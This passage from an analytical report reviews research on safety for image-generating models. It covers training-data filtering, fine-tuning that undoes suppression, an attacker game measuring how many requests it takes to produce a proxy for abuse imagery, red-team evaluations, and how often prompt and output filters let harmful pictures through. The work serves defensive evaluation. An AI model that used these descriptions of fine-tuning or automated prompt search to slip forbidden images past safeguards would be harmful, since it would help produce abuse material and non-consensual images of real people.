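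Friedrich and colleagues explain this by what a model has to learn to produce each kind of image. To draw a naked body, it has to learn what one looks like, and examples teach that directly. Whether a picture is hateful, though, depends on context. The elements of a picture of a crowd jeering at a frightened person also appear in many harmless photographs, so a model can still learn them after the hateful pictures are removed. The researchers suspect that these cases depend more on the text encoder, which has learned what humiliation means.

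The explanation makes sense, but the evidence for its second half is thin. Fewer than 200 of the original training images fall under self-harm, so the outputs had little training data to reflect. The more contaminated training sets repeated images from rare categories especially often, and the model trained on the worst of them produced roughly twice as much hate, self-harm and nudity as the filtered model. Weapons don't fit the explanation well either. They are as visually concrete as any other category and make up over a third of the flagged images, yet removing them changed little. Perhaps the model learned about blades and guns from pictures that LlavaGuard classified as safe.

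Violence is the type of harmful content that models still produce most after harmful images are removed from their training data. Many safety filters concentrate on sexual content and deal poorly with violence and gore, according to *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026). A developer that filters its training data the same way will reduce sexual content, where filtering works best, but leave violence unaddressed.

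### What the text encoder contributes

Friedrich and colleagues compared three text encoders on both filtered and unfiltered data, which shows whether filtering still helps when the encoder is safer.

| Text encoder | Filtered data | Data as found |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma, the standard one | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP, altered to weaken unsafe meanings | 9.6% | 13.0% |

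Filtering lowered the unsafe rate by about three to four percentage points with every encoder, so its benefit adds to that of a safer encoder. Together, filtering and SafeCLIP cut the rate by more than half, from 20.6% to 9.6%. Results vary enough between training runs that the difference between T5-Gemma and ordinary CLIP could be due to chance. That is less likely for SafeCLIP's 9.6%, which is lower than all 25 results from the repeated runs with the standard encoder.

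In May, Friedrich and colleagues concluded from this that the floor was "rooted in the text encoder's own pretraining". By November they had withdrawn the claim, after finding that removing the encoder's "unsafe" signal didn't lower the rate. But that signal was only the average difference between the encoder's outputs for unsafe and safe prompts, so the encoder could still represent unsafe meanings in a more complicated form.

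A safer encoder can also help without the image-generating network losing any ability. *SafeText* (2025) describes retraining only the encoder of a finished model, so that it turns unsafe prompts into very different numbers than before but hardly changes the numbers for safe ones. This largely stops the harmful images, even though the image-generating network is unchanged. The network no longer receives the request in a usable form, as in the experiments where models could draw blue circles but ordinary prompts failed to elicit them. With SafeCLIP, the network trained alongside the altered encoder from the start, so it may have learned less. The published tests don't distinguish between these possibilities.

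A developer that wants this protection has to choose the encoder before training, because a network trained with one encoder can't easily switch to another. A safe encoder needn't make ordinary pictures worse, since Friedrich and colleagues found nearly identical quality with CLIP and SafeCLIP. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) reports a newer safe encoder that blocks about as much as SafeCLIP and follows harmless prompts slightly better.

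### Harmless fine-tuning undoes part of the work

Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all seven models on the same set of about 3,100 harmless, attractive pictures, and every model became less safe. The filtered model worsened most among the full-size models, and its new rate of 25.3% was almost exactly the rate of the model trained on 5% unsafe data before fine-tuning. Filtering still helped, but the gap between the cleanest and the most contaminated model shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

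The rate for the model with SafeCLIP rose by about as much, from 9.2% to 18.6% on a smaller test. The model remained safer than the one with the standard encoder, whose rate rose from 15.8% to 24.5%. Because changing the encoder didn't prevent the rise, the researchers attribute it to the image-generating network.

Other teams have found something similar in models that learned harmful concepts and were then trained to suppress them. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reports that suppressed content can return after fine-tuning on harmless images, sometimes very few, and that it returns more strongly if those images resemble what the developer suppressed. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) reports that, of 43 pictures from an edited FLUX model that had counted as safe, 12 no longer did after fine-tuning. *SPQR* (2025) calls someone who undoes suppression without meaning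 to an "unintentional attacker".

Those models already contained the knowledge, and fine-tuning uncovered it. A filtered model was never trained on the flagged examples, so its decline in safety after fine-tuning needs another explanation. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes all pictures more realistic, including unsafe ones. This fits the final figures but is hard to reconcile with the results from the original training. A quarter of the way through that training, LlavaGuard flagged 29–34% of pictures from both the filtered and unfiltered models. The filtered model's rate then fell by about half as its pictures improved.

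The classifier may mislabel crude or broken images as unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues saw this when a long fine-tuning run made the SafeCLIP model produce broken images that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe, so they used a shorter run for the comparison above. Some of the increase after fine-tuning might therefore come from mislabeled images rather than harmful content. People would have to inspect the images to find out.

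### How clean is "zero"?

The filtered training set is counted as having zero unsafe images because LlavaGuard flagged none, and LlavaGuard also classified the outputs. If it consistently misses certain kinds of unsafe images, they will stay in the training data and go uncounted in the outputs, making the remaining rate of unsafe outputs look lower than it is. If its misses are more random, the unsafe images left in the training data could be contributing to that rate.

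Three other classifiers scored the same outputs and put the filtered model's rate of harmful images between 9.2% and 19.3%, so the estimate of how much harmful output remains after filtering depends heavily on the classifier. On all four classifiers, the filtered model was the safest of the full-size models, and outputs became more harmful as the training data did. The direction of the effect is therefore much more reliable than any single percentage. Correcting the percentages for classifier error requires a separate analysis.

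When the same three classifiers checked the supposedly clean training images, at least two flagged about 80,000 of them, or 1.0%. Friedrich and colleagues consider this far too few to explain the floor. Their own experiment weakens that argument, because 1.2% of unsafe images added four points.

Their better answer is that the training set passed by all four classifiers still gave 13.6%. Even that small improvement may not be due entirely to stricter filtering. When they compared two sets of about 769,000 images each, the strictly filtered set gave 13.8% and the ordinarily filtered one 15.3%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. All four classifiers could have missed the same kinds of harmful images, but they would have had to miss many of them to account for the harmful output that remains.

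The original training pictures all came from other image generators, mainly FLUX and Midjourney, so the model might have inherited a tendency to produce unsafe images from them. To test this, the researchers trained on 1.5 million real web photographs that LlavaGuard had rated safe, and the unsafe rate rose to 23.1%. Unsafe output therefore persists after filtering even when the training pictures aren't synthetic. The researchers didn't train a matching model on unfiltered photographs, so the test doesn't show how much filtering helps with real ones.

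Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the model probably assembles unsafe pictures from safe parts, because missed images, synthetic data and a simple encoder signal all seem unlikely explanations. Black Forest Labs (2026) says it filters out nudity partly for the same reason, since users might combine lawful features into an unlawful image. The conclusion is reasonable, but Friedrich and colleagues reached it by elimination and never removed the safe parts to see whether the unsafe pictures disappeared. GLIDE's developers came closer to that experiment when they removed all images of people from the training data, since nearly all the listed harms involve people.

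None of these percentages is a rate for CSAM or NCII. Friedrich and colleagues did not train or test on anything that meets a legal definition of illegal content, and they note that doing so would have been unlawful. The floor for illegal images could be much lower than 16.6%, or higher for someone who knows what to ask for.

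## Is it enough to remove one half of a forbidden combination?

If a model can assemble a forbidden picture from permitted parts, a developer might try removing one of the parts. Sexual images of children combine children and sexual content, so a model that has learned about only one of them should be unable to combine the two.

The best-known version of this advice is in Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024). Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, wrote the guidance with the organisation All Tech Is Human and several AI companies. Under the guidance, anyone training an open model should make "best efforts" to keep pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. Developers of models that make people look younger should use no adult sexual content at all.

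Thorn gives compositional generalisation as its reason and cites experiments by Okawa and colleagues. It rates the measure's impact as "significant", the higher of its two ratings, which it defines as game-changing. It expects separation to make a model harder to misuse directly, harder to fine-tune for misuse, and less likely to produce such a picture by accident.

### What companies have promised

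Thorn (2024) reports that ten companies signed up to its principles in April 2024: Stability AI, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Metaphysic and the model-sharing site Civitai. Invoke joined in July.

The companies' pledge is vaguer than the advice. They promised to address the risk of having pictures of children alongside adult sexual content, which doesn't commit them to removing either. Meta (2024) added that it would apply the principles "as appropriate".

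A year later, *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) published the companies' own accounts of their progress, which Thorn did not audit. Of the companies that described their training data there, only Metaphysic, which makes video effects for film studios, said it separates sexual content from pictures of children. It said its sexual-content detector is about 95% accurate and its age-estimation tools are generally less accurate. Mistral AI said it removes all nudity, but it gets its image generator from Black Forest Labs. Google, Meta and OpenAI described removing abuse material but did not mention the combination. Some companies pointed to reports published elsewhere, so they may do more than these accounts show.

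Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year, warns that removing CSAM from training data "isn't enough" and that more companies need a way to deal with combination. In December 2025, Thorn (2025) announced a further safety protocol, written with the UK government's AI Security Institute, that covers model training and later stages.

Other developers remove the other half of the combination, adult sexual content. McDowell writes in *Our Approach to Child Safety* (2026) that Runway, which makes image and video generators, screens its training data for sexual content involving adults as well as minors.

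When Thorn published its advice, nobody had tested whether removing children from the data would work. Creţu and colleagues released the first test in December 2025 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. They chose to remove children because "a person under 18" is a narrower and clearer category than "sexually explicit conduct", which even specialists find hard to define.

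### Finding the children

A developer who wants to remove pictures of children first has to find them. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic detectors on hand-labelled samples from two collections of captioned web images. One sample had 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M, a collection of about 2.3 million pictures with carefully cleaned captions. The other had 2,000 pictures from LAION-Face, which has about 34 million pictures that show faces, with much messier captions.

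Some of the detectors estimate ages from faces, and some are general models that answer questions about a picture. Others search the caption for words such as "toddler" or have a language model read it. The table gives the best detector of each type. Recall is the share of child pictures the detector caught, and the false positive rate is the share of other pictures it wrongly flagged.

| What the detector uses | CC3M: recall | CC3M: false positives | LAION-Face: recall | LAION-Face: false positives |
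|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Image only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Image and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

Captions alone are a poor way to find pictures of children, because people don't mention what is obvious in a picture. In the CC3M sample, only about a tenth of the captions on pictures of children contained the word "child" or "children". Searching captions still helps, because it finds some children that the image detectors miss.

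The best combined detectors flag a picture if either the image or the caption suggests a child, so they also combine the false positives of both methods. The best detector on CC3M searched captions for a long list of words, even inside other words, so "brat", which was on the list, would match "celebration".

Because of those mistakes, the detector removed 27.2% of CC3M, although only about 7% of the collection shows a child. Roughly three-quarters of the removed pictures therefore had no child in them.

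On LAION-Face, the most accurate method took 7.5 seconds per picture and required two commercial services. Checking the whole collection one picture at a time would have taken about eight years, and the researchers estimated the cost at $23,400. They again used the method that had performed best on CC3M, although its recall on LAION-Face was only 87.3%.

Creţu and colleagues estimate that at least 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M after filtering, and about 519,000 in LAION-Face. Verma, Rassin and colleagues estimate that a model needs 200 to 600 pictures to imitate one face or art style. If a similar threshold applied to children in general, which is uncertain, a detector would have to find about 99.6% of the pictures of children in CC3M to leave fewer than 600, and over 99.98% of those in LAION-Face. Both figures are well above what any detector in the comparison achieved.

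### A game against the model

Creţu and colleagues trained one model on each full collection and another on its filtered version. Within each pair, they kept the training method, image order and random noise the same, so only the filtering differed. They trained only the image-generating network from scratch. As is usual, they used a ready-made CLIP text encoder, whose training data had not been filtered to remove children.

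For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers couldn't test the models on abuse material. They used a harmless proxy, a child wearing glasses, in which "wearing glasses" stands in for "sexually explicit conduct". They picked glasses because, like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable people are and whether they look like children.

They describe misuse as a game between an attacker and the developer, an idea they borrowed from cryptography. A round of the game has four steps:

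1. The attacker alters the model, or leaves it as it is.
2. The attacker picks a request and some starting noise.
3. The model generates a picture.
4. A judge decides whether the picture shows what the attacker wanted. If it does, the attacker wins.

The attacker's goal can be more specific than "any child wearing glasses". The judge could also require a photorealistic picture, a certain age or a particular person's face. Each extra condition makes the game harder for the attacker to win.

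A perfectly safe model would be one against which no attacker could ever win, but nobody can prove that about an image model. Creţu and colleagues therefore ask how long a win would take. A developer could call a model safe against a given attacker if

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

where t₁ is the time needed to alter the model, t₂ the time needed to generate and check one picture, Q the number of requests the attacker needs, and t_max a period that the developer considers long enough. They give 20 years as an example.

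Anyone can alter an open-weight model, so its developer needs t₁ to be very large, ideally about as long as it takes to train a model from scratch. The developer of a closed-weight model can usually prevent alterations and needs Q to be very large instead.

### How many requests it takes

Q comes from a short calculation. Let r be the chance that a single request succeeds. If requests are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − r)^n. Q is the smallest n for which

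1 − (1 − r)^n ≥ 0.95

so it is the number of requests that gives the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success.

If r is 23%, eleven requests give a 94.4% chance of success and twelve give 95.7%, so Q is 12. Any r between about 22% and 24% gives the same Q.

The filtered CC3M model needed twelve requests, a result based on 900 requests that the researchers wrote in advance. The filtered LAION-Face model needed nine, which implies that between 28% and 31% of requests succeeded. The judges were 1,135 people recruited online, and at least three of them rated each picture. A rating counted as a success if the person was at least slightly confident that the picture showed a child wearing glasses.

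Filtering forces an attacker to send up to about ten more requests, according to Koltermann (2026) in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, an article from Creţu's research centre. The unfiltered CC3M model must therefore have needed only two or three requests, so more than 60% of its requests succeeded. Filtering cut the success rate by well over half, but an attacker can make up for that by sending another ten requests.

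The researchers also tried an automated search that repeatedly rewrote a request based on the resulting pictures. This lowered Q to nine for CC3M and seven for LAION-Face. Both figures make the attack look easier than it is, because they leave out the trial pictures generated during the search. The search saves an attacker from having to think up new wordings, but it may not reduce the number of requests.

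### Older children

The children in the filtered models' pictures looked much older. The table gives the average age raters estimated, counting only pictures they judged to show a child wearing glasses.

| Model | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered, prewritten requests | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, automated search | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned on pictures of children | 11.3 | 9.9 |

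The law that Creţu and colleagues quote sets the age limit at 18, so a sexual picture of someone who looks 15 is still illegal, and a filter that makes a model produce teenagers instead of seven-year-olds hasn't solved the problem. But the headline numbers understate the filter's effect because they count a picture of a teenager as a full success for the attacker. If the game had required a young child, the filtered models would have needed more than the twelve or nine requests reported. Since the average apparent ages were around 15, some of the successes were probably also borderline cases that another group of raters would have called adults.

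### After someone alters the model

For the last row of the table, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on a small set of ordinary pictures of children. They did not choose pictures with glasses, because they assumed that an attacker would find the missing half easier to get than the whole combination.

Fine-tuning undid nearly all the protection. The fine-tuned CC3M model needed one more request than the unfiltered model, and the fine-tuned LAION-Face model needed no more. But some of the age difference remained. After adjusting for the style and quality of the pictures, the researchers found that the children still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models.

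A related kind of fine-tuning teaches a model to depict one particular person. The researchers fine-tuned models to depict three child actors who became famous after the training pictures were collected, so that the models would have learned as little about them as about any other child. Filtering did not significantly affect whether the pictures showed a child wearing glasses or whether raters recognised the child.

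The test was small because the researchers thought it wrong to send pictures of identifiable children to strangers. They used five internal raters and only ten pictures per child from each model, so they could have missed a modest effect of filtering. Still, the result makes sense, because the attacker supplies the pictures that the filter was supposed to keep out.

### A perfect filter

All of these models had seen some children, because the detectors missed thousands. Would a perfect filter have held?

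Nobody can filter a large dataset perfectly, so Creţu and colleagues simulated a perfect filter by using Sprigatito, a Pokémon character too new to be in the model's training data. They prompted the model with the character's name and with 20 written descriptions, using each description five times, but it never produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of Sprigatito, it could generate the character wearing glasses.

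The name may have helped, because it contains "gatito", Spanish for a small cat, and the model could already generate cats. The researchers repeated the test with the letters of the name scrambled into nonsense. The character came back again, but at first the model couldn't reliably put glasses on it. After more extensive retraining, it did so in 85 of 100 images, compared with 87 under the real name.

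A perfect filter stopped people who could only type requests, at least for Sprigatito, but not people who could retrain the model. The first result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Sprigatito is a specific design that nobody could guess from its parts, whereas children share most of their features with adults. A model that had never seen a child might get closer to one by drawing a small adult with a round face. Also, only one researcher judged the pictures, although people are less likely to disagree about a cartoon cat with glasses than about a person's age.

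### What else disappears

Removing children from a dataset also removes whatever tends to appear in pictures with them. Creţu and colleagues first checked whether this harmed the models, using a standard measure of overall picture quality. The measure hardly changed, and only two of the eight comparisons between filtered and unfiltered models showed a significant difference. They then used the models to generate 50 pictures of each of three things that often appear with children: a playground, a mother and a woman.

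The filtered LAION-Face model often failed to draw a recognisable playground, but the filtered CC3M model did not get significantly worse at drawing them. The researchers suspect this is because every picture in LAION-Face has a face in it, and the faces at playgrounds mostly belong to children, so the filter removed most of the playgrounds along with the children. More than half of the pictures in CC3M have no people in them, which probably left enough empty playgrounds to learn from.

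Mothers became about 12 years older in the CC3M model and 9 years older in the LAION-Face model. Filtered LAION-Face models were also more likely to draw women and mothers as paintings or in other artistic styles when nobody had asked for them. Koltermann adds that unfiltered models often drew mothers holding babies, and that the babies disappeared in the filtered models, as expected.

The researchers trained another pair of models using detectors with far fewer false positives, which didn't reliably help. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer looked more like paintings. But the new CC3M model drew significantly fewer playgrounds than the unfiltered one, a drop the cruder filter had not caused.

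Some of this would probably improve with more data, since a collection of billions of images would still have plenty of playgrounds after filtering. The skew toward older mothers is harder to fix. If a filter removes a larger share of the pictures of young mothers than of older ones, the remaining mothers will be older on average, however large the collection is. OpenAI had the same problem when its filters for sexual content removed more images of women than of men.

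### How far the conclusion goes

Creţu and colleagues conclude that child filtering gives closed-weight models limited protection and open-weight models none.

For closed models, "limited" seems right, but it describes data filtering on its own. A company that runs its own service can add other safeguards, and their effects multiply. For example, if requests succeed 70% of the time without data filtering and 23% with it, an output filter that independently blocks 90% of the successful pictures would cut those rates to 7% and 2.3%. The number of requests needed would rise to 42 and 129. An extra 87 requests gives a company many more chances to notice and ban someone than an extra ten. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test filtering together with other defences, and they point out that attackers can spread their requests over several accounts.

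For open models, "none" is accurate for anyone prepared to fine-tune. This is a problem for Thorn's advice, which was written specifically for open models and which Thorn expected to make harmful fine-tuning harder. Thorn also hoped to stop models from accidentally producing abusive pictures in response to innocent requests. Creţu and colleagues always asked for a child, so their results don't show whether the advice prevents such accidents. Preventing them could still be reason enough to keep the two halves apart.

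The models were small by commercial standards. Creţu and colleagues argue that larger ones would be easier to misuse, because the detector would miss more children in a bigger dataset and a better model would learn more from them. Models trained on LAION-Face did need fewer requests than those trained on CC3M. But that comparison doesn't isolate size, because the detector also missed twice as large a share of the children in LAION-Face, and every picture in that dataset has a face. The argument is plausible, but checking it would require a test on a commercial-scale model.

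The bigger uncertainty is the use of glasses as a proxy. Glasses are a small, common object in a predictable place, so adding them to a face is about as easy as combining concepts gets. Abuse images involve bodies and poses, which the study didn't cover, and Creţu and colleagues say that models may handle the real combination differently. If models find that combination harder, filtering protects better than the glasses test suggests.

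Glasses are also a flawed test of combination, because some of the thousands of children that the detector missed were probably wearing them. The filtered models may have been trained on a few examples of exactly the kind of picture that the researchers asked for. The study measures what happens when a developer filters with the best practical tools, which is what matters for policy, but it can't show whether the models combined two concepts or reproduced a combination from their training data.

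Even with these doubts, filtering is not a sufficient defence on its own. Each doubt might mean that a user needs more requests, perhaps many more, but someone who is already breaking the law may be happy to let a computer run for days. Creţu told Koltermann that filtering makes the pictures harder to generate, "but not hard enough to stop a determined user".

### Why filtering lasts longer in language models

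Filtering has held up much better against fine-tuning in at least one other setting. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the text they used to train language models. They then tried to teach the models the missing material over 10,000 training steps, using about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still did worse on questions about that material than an ordinary model, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either, although it did make Friedrich and colleagues' filtered image models less safe.

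Filtering probably worked here because O'Brien and colleagues removed precise scientific facts, which appear in only a small share of documents and which a model can't work out from everything else it has read. Replacing those facts takes expert material, and they note that the test questions and documents they relied on had cost over $200,000 to produce. They suspect that filtering works less well against general tendencies such as toxicity, which don't depend on precise knowledge. Their result is also limited because they tested fairly small models with stand-in questions. The filtered models could still use the missing facts when someone supplied them in the prompt, and no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

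Pictures of children, unlike expert knowledge, are everywhere, and a model needs few of them because it has already learned most of what it needs from pictures of adults. Adult sexual content is also easy to find and can be learned from few examples, so developers such as Runway that remove it instead should not expect their filters to withstand fine-tuning any better. Removing it may give more protection against people who can only type requests, but Creţu and colleagues didn't test this, and the models that Friedrich and colleagues trained without flagged nudity still produced some nudity.

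## How much do safety filters catch?

Filtering the training data makes forbidden pictures harder to get, but Creţu and colleagues found that it won't stop someone who keeps trying. A company that runs its own service can also block individual requests and pictures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives a good idea of how well that works, because OpenAI measured the two filters separately and together.

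### One test, two percentages

OpenAI wrote 3,112 adversarial prompts covering violence, sexual content and the other subjects in its rules. The model generated an image for each one, even where the prompt filter would have refused the request. An AI judge assessed each image ten times, and its consensus was that 685 (22%) broke the rules. This let OpenAI work out which of the 685 each filter would have stopped.

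| | Prompt filter caught it | Prompt filter missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter caught it | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Output filter missed it | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

The output filter caught 87.3% of the harmful pictures and the prompt filter caught 77.2%. A picture reaches the user only if both filters miss it, so together they caught more, 96.1%, and let 27 pictures through.

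OpenAI also reports that 99.1% of the results were safe. This figure is based on the same 27 missed pictures, but counts them as a share of all 3,112 pictures instead of the 685 harmful ones. Because the other 2,427 pictures broke no rule, a pair of filters that caught nothing would still have scored 78%.

The 96.1% figure is the filters' recall. The other figure is for the whole system, including the model, and equals 100% minus the leak rate. A harmful picture got through for 0.87% of the prompts.

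Recall can fall while the leak rate barely changes. OpenAI ran the same test on the model's "thinking" mode, which reasons about a request before drawing. Only 6.7% of those pictures were harmful, because OpenAI had trained this mode to answer a forbidden request with an acceptable picture. The filters caught only 87.5% of the harmful ones, so harmful pictures got past them three times as often as before. But because fewer pictures were harmful in the first place, the leak rate was 0.84%, practically the same as before. Comparing recall alone would make thinking mode seem much less safe.

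OpenAI doesn't explain the lower recall. Perhaps the training dealt with the obvious requests and left the subtle ones, which are also harder for filters to catch. The thinking-mode figures come from 6,944 pictures, but OpenAI got that many by running the same prompts more than once, so the figures are weaker evidence than if each picture had come from a different prompt.

### Do both filters miss the same pictures?

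Two filters protect best when they make different mistakes. If the mistakes in the first test had been unrelated, the share of harmful pictures caught would have been about

1 − (87/685) × (156/685) = 97.1%

and about 20 pictures would have got through instead of 27. The prompt filter caught 78% of the pictures that the output filter also caught, but only 69% of the ones that the output filter missed. So some pictures seem to have been hard for both. One possible reason is that OpenAI's output monitor reads the request as well as looking at the picture, so the same misleading wording could affect both filters.

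The evidence for these shared blind spots is weak, though. Even if the filters' mistakes were unrelated, chance would produce a gap this large in about one test in 20. In thinking mode the gap almost disappears, with recall at 87.5% compared with the 88.0% expected if the mistakes were unrelated.

It would be more serious if the filters and the judge missed the same kinds of harm. Any harm the judge misses goes uncounted, as with LlavaGuard in Friedrich and colleagues' experiments, so the published recall covers only the harm the judge detected. OpenAI doesn't report how often people agree with its judge, which matters for estimating real-world numbers from these results.

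### Results by category

In September 2026, OpenAI published a more detailed test of the two Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, and retested Images 2.0 on the same prompts.

| Category | Sunburst: safe picture | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: unsafe picture shown | Flare: unsafe picture shown | Images 2.0: unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
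| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |
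| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

Sexual content depends almost entirely on the filters. Sunburst gave a safe picture for only about one sexual prompt in ten, and the filters blocked more than 99% of the rest. For wrongdoing, which covers violent and nonviolent offences, the model usually drew something safe, but the filters blocked only about 78% of the rest. Nudity is easy to see, whereas a filter has to understand what a picture is for before it can tell that it would help someone commit a crime. (These shares are approximate, because OpenAI's definitions leave open whether every blocked request would really have produced an unsafe picture.)

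OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between Images 2.0 and Sunburst in unsafe pictures shown, either overall or in any category, although the overall leak rate fell from 1.64% with Images 2.0 to 1.09% with Sunburst. It used McNemar's test, which compares two models prompt by prompt and considers only the prompts where their results differ. With leaks this rare, there are few such prompts. OpenAI doesn't state how many prompts each category had, but the percentages for sexual content fit a set of 193, in which case Images 2.0 leaked four pictures and Sunburst leaked one. The extremism figures fit a set of 39, where one leaked picture would be 2.56%.

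Both new models drew safe pictures significantly more often than Images 2.0 did, so there is better evidence of progress in the models than in what reaches users. But OpenAI made 60 comparisons without adjusting for their number, so a few could look significant by chance.

Images 2.0's leak rate was 0.87% in April and 1.64% in the September retest. Harder prompts, a stricter judge or different filter settings could explain the increase, but OpenAI doesn't say which applied. On the same prompts, Sunburst leaked less than Images 2.0, at 1.09%. Leak rates depend on the test set as well as the product, so comparing Sunburst's rate with the April figure would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's safeguards had got worse. Comparing rates published by different companies would be even less meaningful.

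The figures above describe the version before Images 2.6, which OpenAI released in November and which has a separate card on the company's *Deployment safety* page. Outside testers also obtained forbidden pictures from OpenAI's and Google's systems in 2026, according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) and gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026).

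Neither the April nor the September card gives separate results for edits to uploaded photographs. This is a significant gap for NCII, which depicts real people.

### Testing a model that people can run without filters

Before releasing its FLUX.2 models, Black Forest Labs had an outside firm, Cinder, test them, including on image edits. Users of an open-weight model can leave out the filters, so what the model itself will draw matters most. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts aimed at producing CSAM or NCII. Some asked for forbidden content directly, while others tried to build it by combining features that are acceptable individually. Human reviewers classified the results.

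Cinder ran the same evaluation on other companies' open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Black Forest Labs reports that its five models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models. The company also had Cinder test earlier versions of its models, and found that its suppression training had removed 77% to 98% of their vulnerabilities. The smallest models, which people are most likely to run at home, had the fewest vulnerabilities left.

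These results are encouraging, but they are all relative. The published chart compares each model's rate with that of the worst one tested, Hunyuan Image 3.0, and doesn't give Hunyuan's own rate. A model ten times better than Hunyuan would produce forbidden pictures for about 190 of the 3,800 prompts if Hunyuan did so for half of them, but for only about four if Hunyuan did so for 1%. The chart would look the same in both cases, although the first model would be much less safe to release to the public.

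The comparison also isn't perfectly even, because Cinder didn't test editing on models that can only generate images from text. Black Forest Labs commissioned the evaluation and chose what to publish, although it deserves credit for paying outsiders to test the models and for describing the limits.

Fine-tuning by users is still the most important limit. Cinder's evaluation did not cover it, and it undid the protection in Creţu and colleagues' experiments. FLUX.2 might hold up better because its developer combined data filtering with suppression training, but the 77–98% reduction is not evidence of that. Black Forest Labs adds that ordinary moderation filters can nearly eliminate the remaining vulnerabilities, though they help only if whoever offers the model to users turns them on.

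### Harmless parts, harmful whole

A picture can also be harmful without containing anything that a filter would recognise as harmful. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TwoHamsters*, built a test from such cases. (Hamsters are solitary, and two in one cage may fight to the death.) They define a dangerous pair of concepts, v¹ and v², by the condition

F(v¹) ∧ F(v²) ∧ ¬F(v¹ ⊕ v²)

where F means "safe under the rules" and ⊕ means putting both concepts in one picture. In words, each is fine alone, but the two together are not. A mosque is harmless and so is a pig, but a picture that puts them together can be an insult to Muslims.

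The researchers had language models suggest pairs from the viewpoints of people with different cultures and beliefs, and a committee of experts chose 51 of them. They then collected or generated more than 100,000 prompts, excluded any with openly harmful words, and cut the rest to 17,500. They tested seven existing filters on a fifth of these prompts, none of which the filters had been trained on.

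| Filter | What it checks | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 81.5% |
| Q16 | Image | 52.7% |
| LlavaGuard | Image | 41.1% |
| MultiHeaded | Image | 21.7% |
| PerspectiveVision | Image | 18.6% |
| NSFW-I | Image | 0.7% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | Image | 0.0% |

Most of these filters were trained on pictures in which the harm is visible, such as nudity or blood, and a picture of a mosque and a pig shows nothing like that. When Zhang and colleagues checked this with CLIP, the harmful combinations fell between the two groups of harmless pictures and matched a plain description of their contents better than any description of harm. A filter that relies on features like these has little basis for blocking such pictures.

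Zhang and colleagues made small changes to MultiHeaded's basic design and trained it on their own pairs, and its recall rose from 21.7% to 99.5%, so the filters' designs were not the main problem. But the new detector achieved this partly by looking pairs up in a list. One part of it classifies safety in general and was right only about 80% of the time, while other parts recognise the individual concepts and were right more than 98% of the time. When these parts detect both halves of a listed pair with high confidence, the detector uses the listed verdict. That can't work for unlisted pairs. On harmful combinations from another collection, the correlation between its scores and human ratings fell from 0.83 to 0.49. The researchers call it a tool for their benchmark and not a filter to deploy, since new insults keep appearing and old ones change their meaning.

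Some of the pairs are also debatable. The illegal content category includes playing cards paired with a gambling chip, and a child paired with an arcade. A filter that allows a picture of a poker game is arguably working as it should, so a recall of 0% is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. Zhang and colleagues say that the figures measure the filters' coverage of the benchmark rather than their performance in real use.

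LlavaGuard's result still matters for Friedrich and colleagues' training experiments because they relied on LlavaGuard. If their filtered models were combining safe parts into unsafe pictures, as they suspect, LlavaGuard may have missed many of those pictures, and the true floor could be higher than 16.6%.

Better image models make this problem worse. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the harmful combination for 59% of the prompts, and the much newer FLUX.1 did so for 99.5%. The older model's rate was lower only because it was worse at putting two requested things into one picture.

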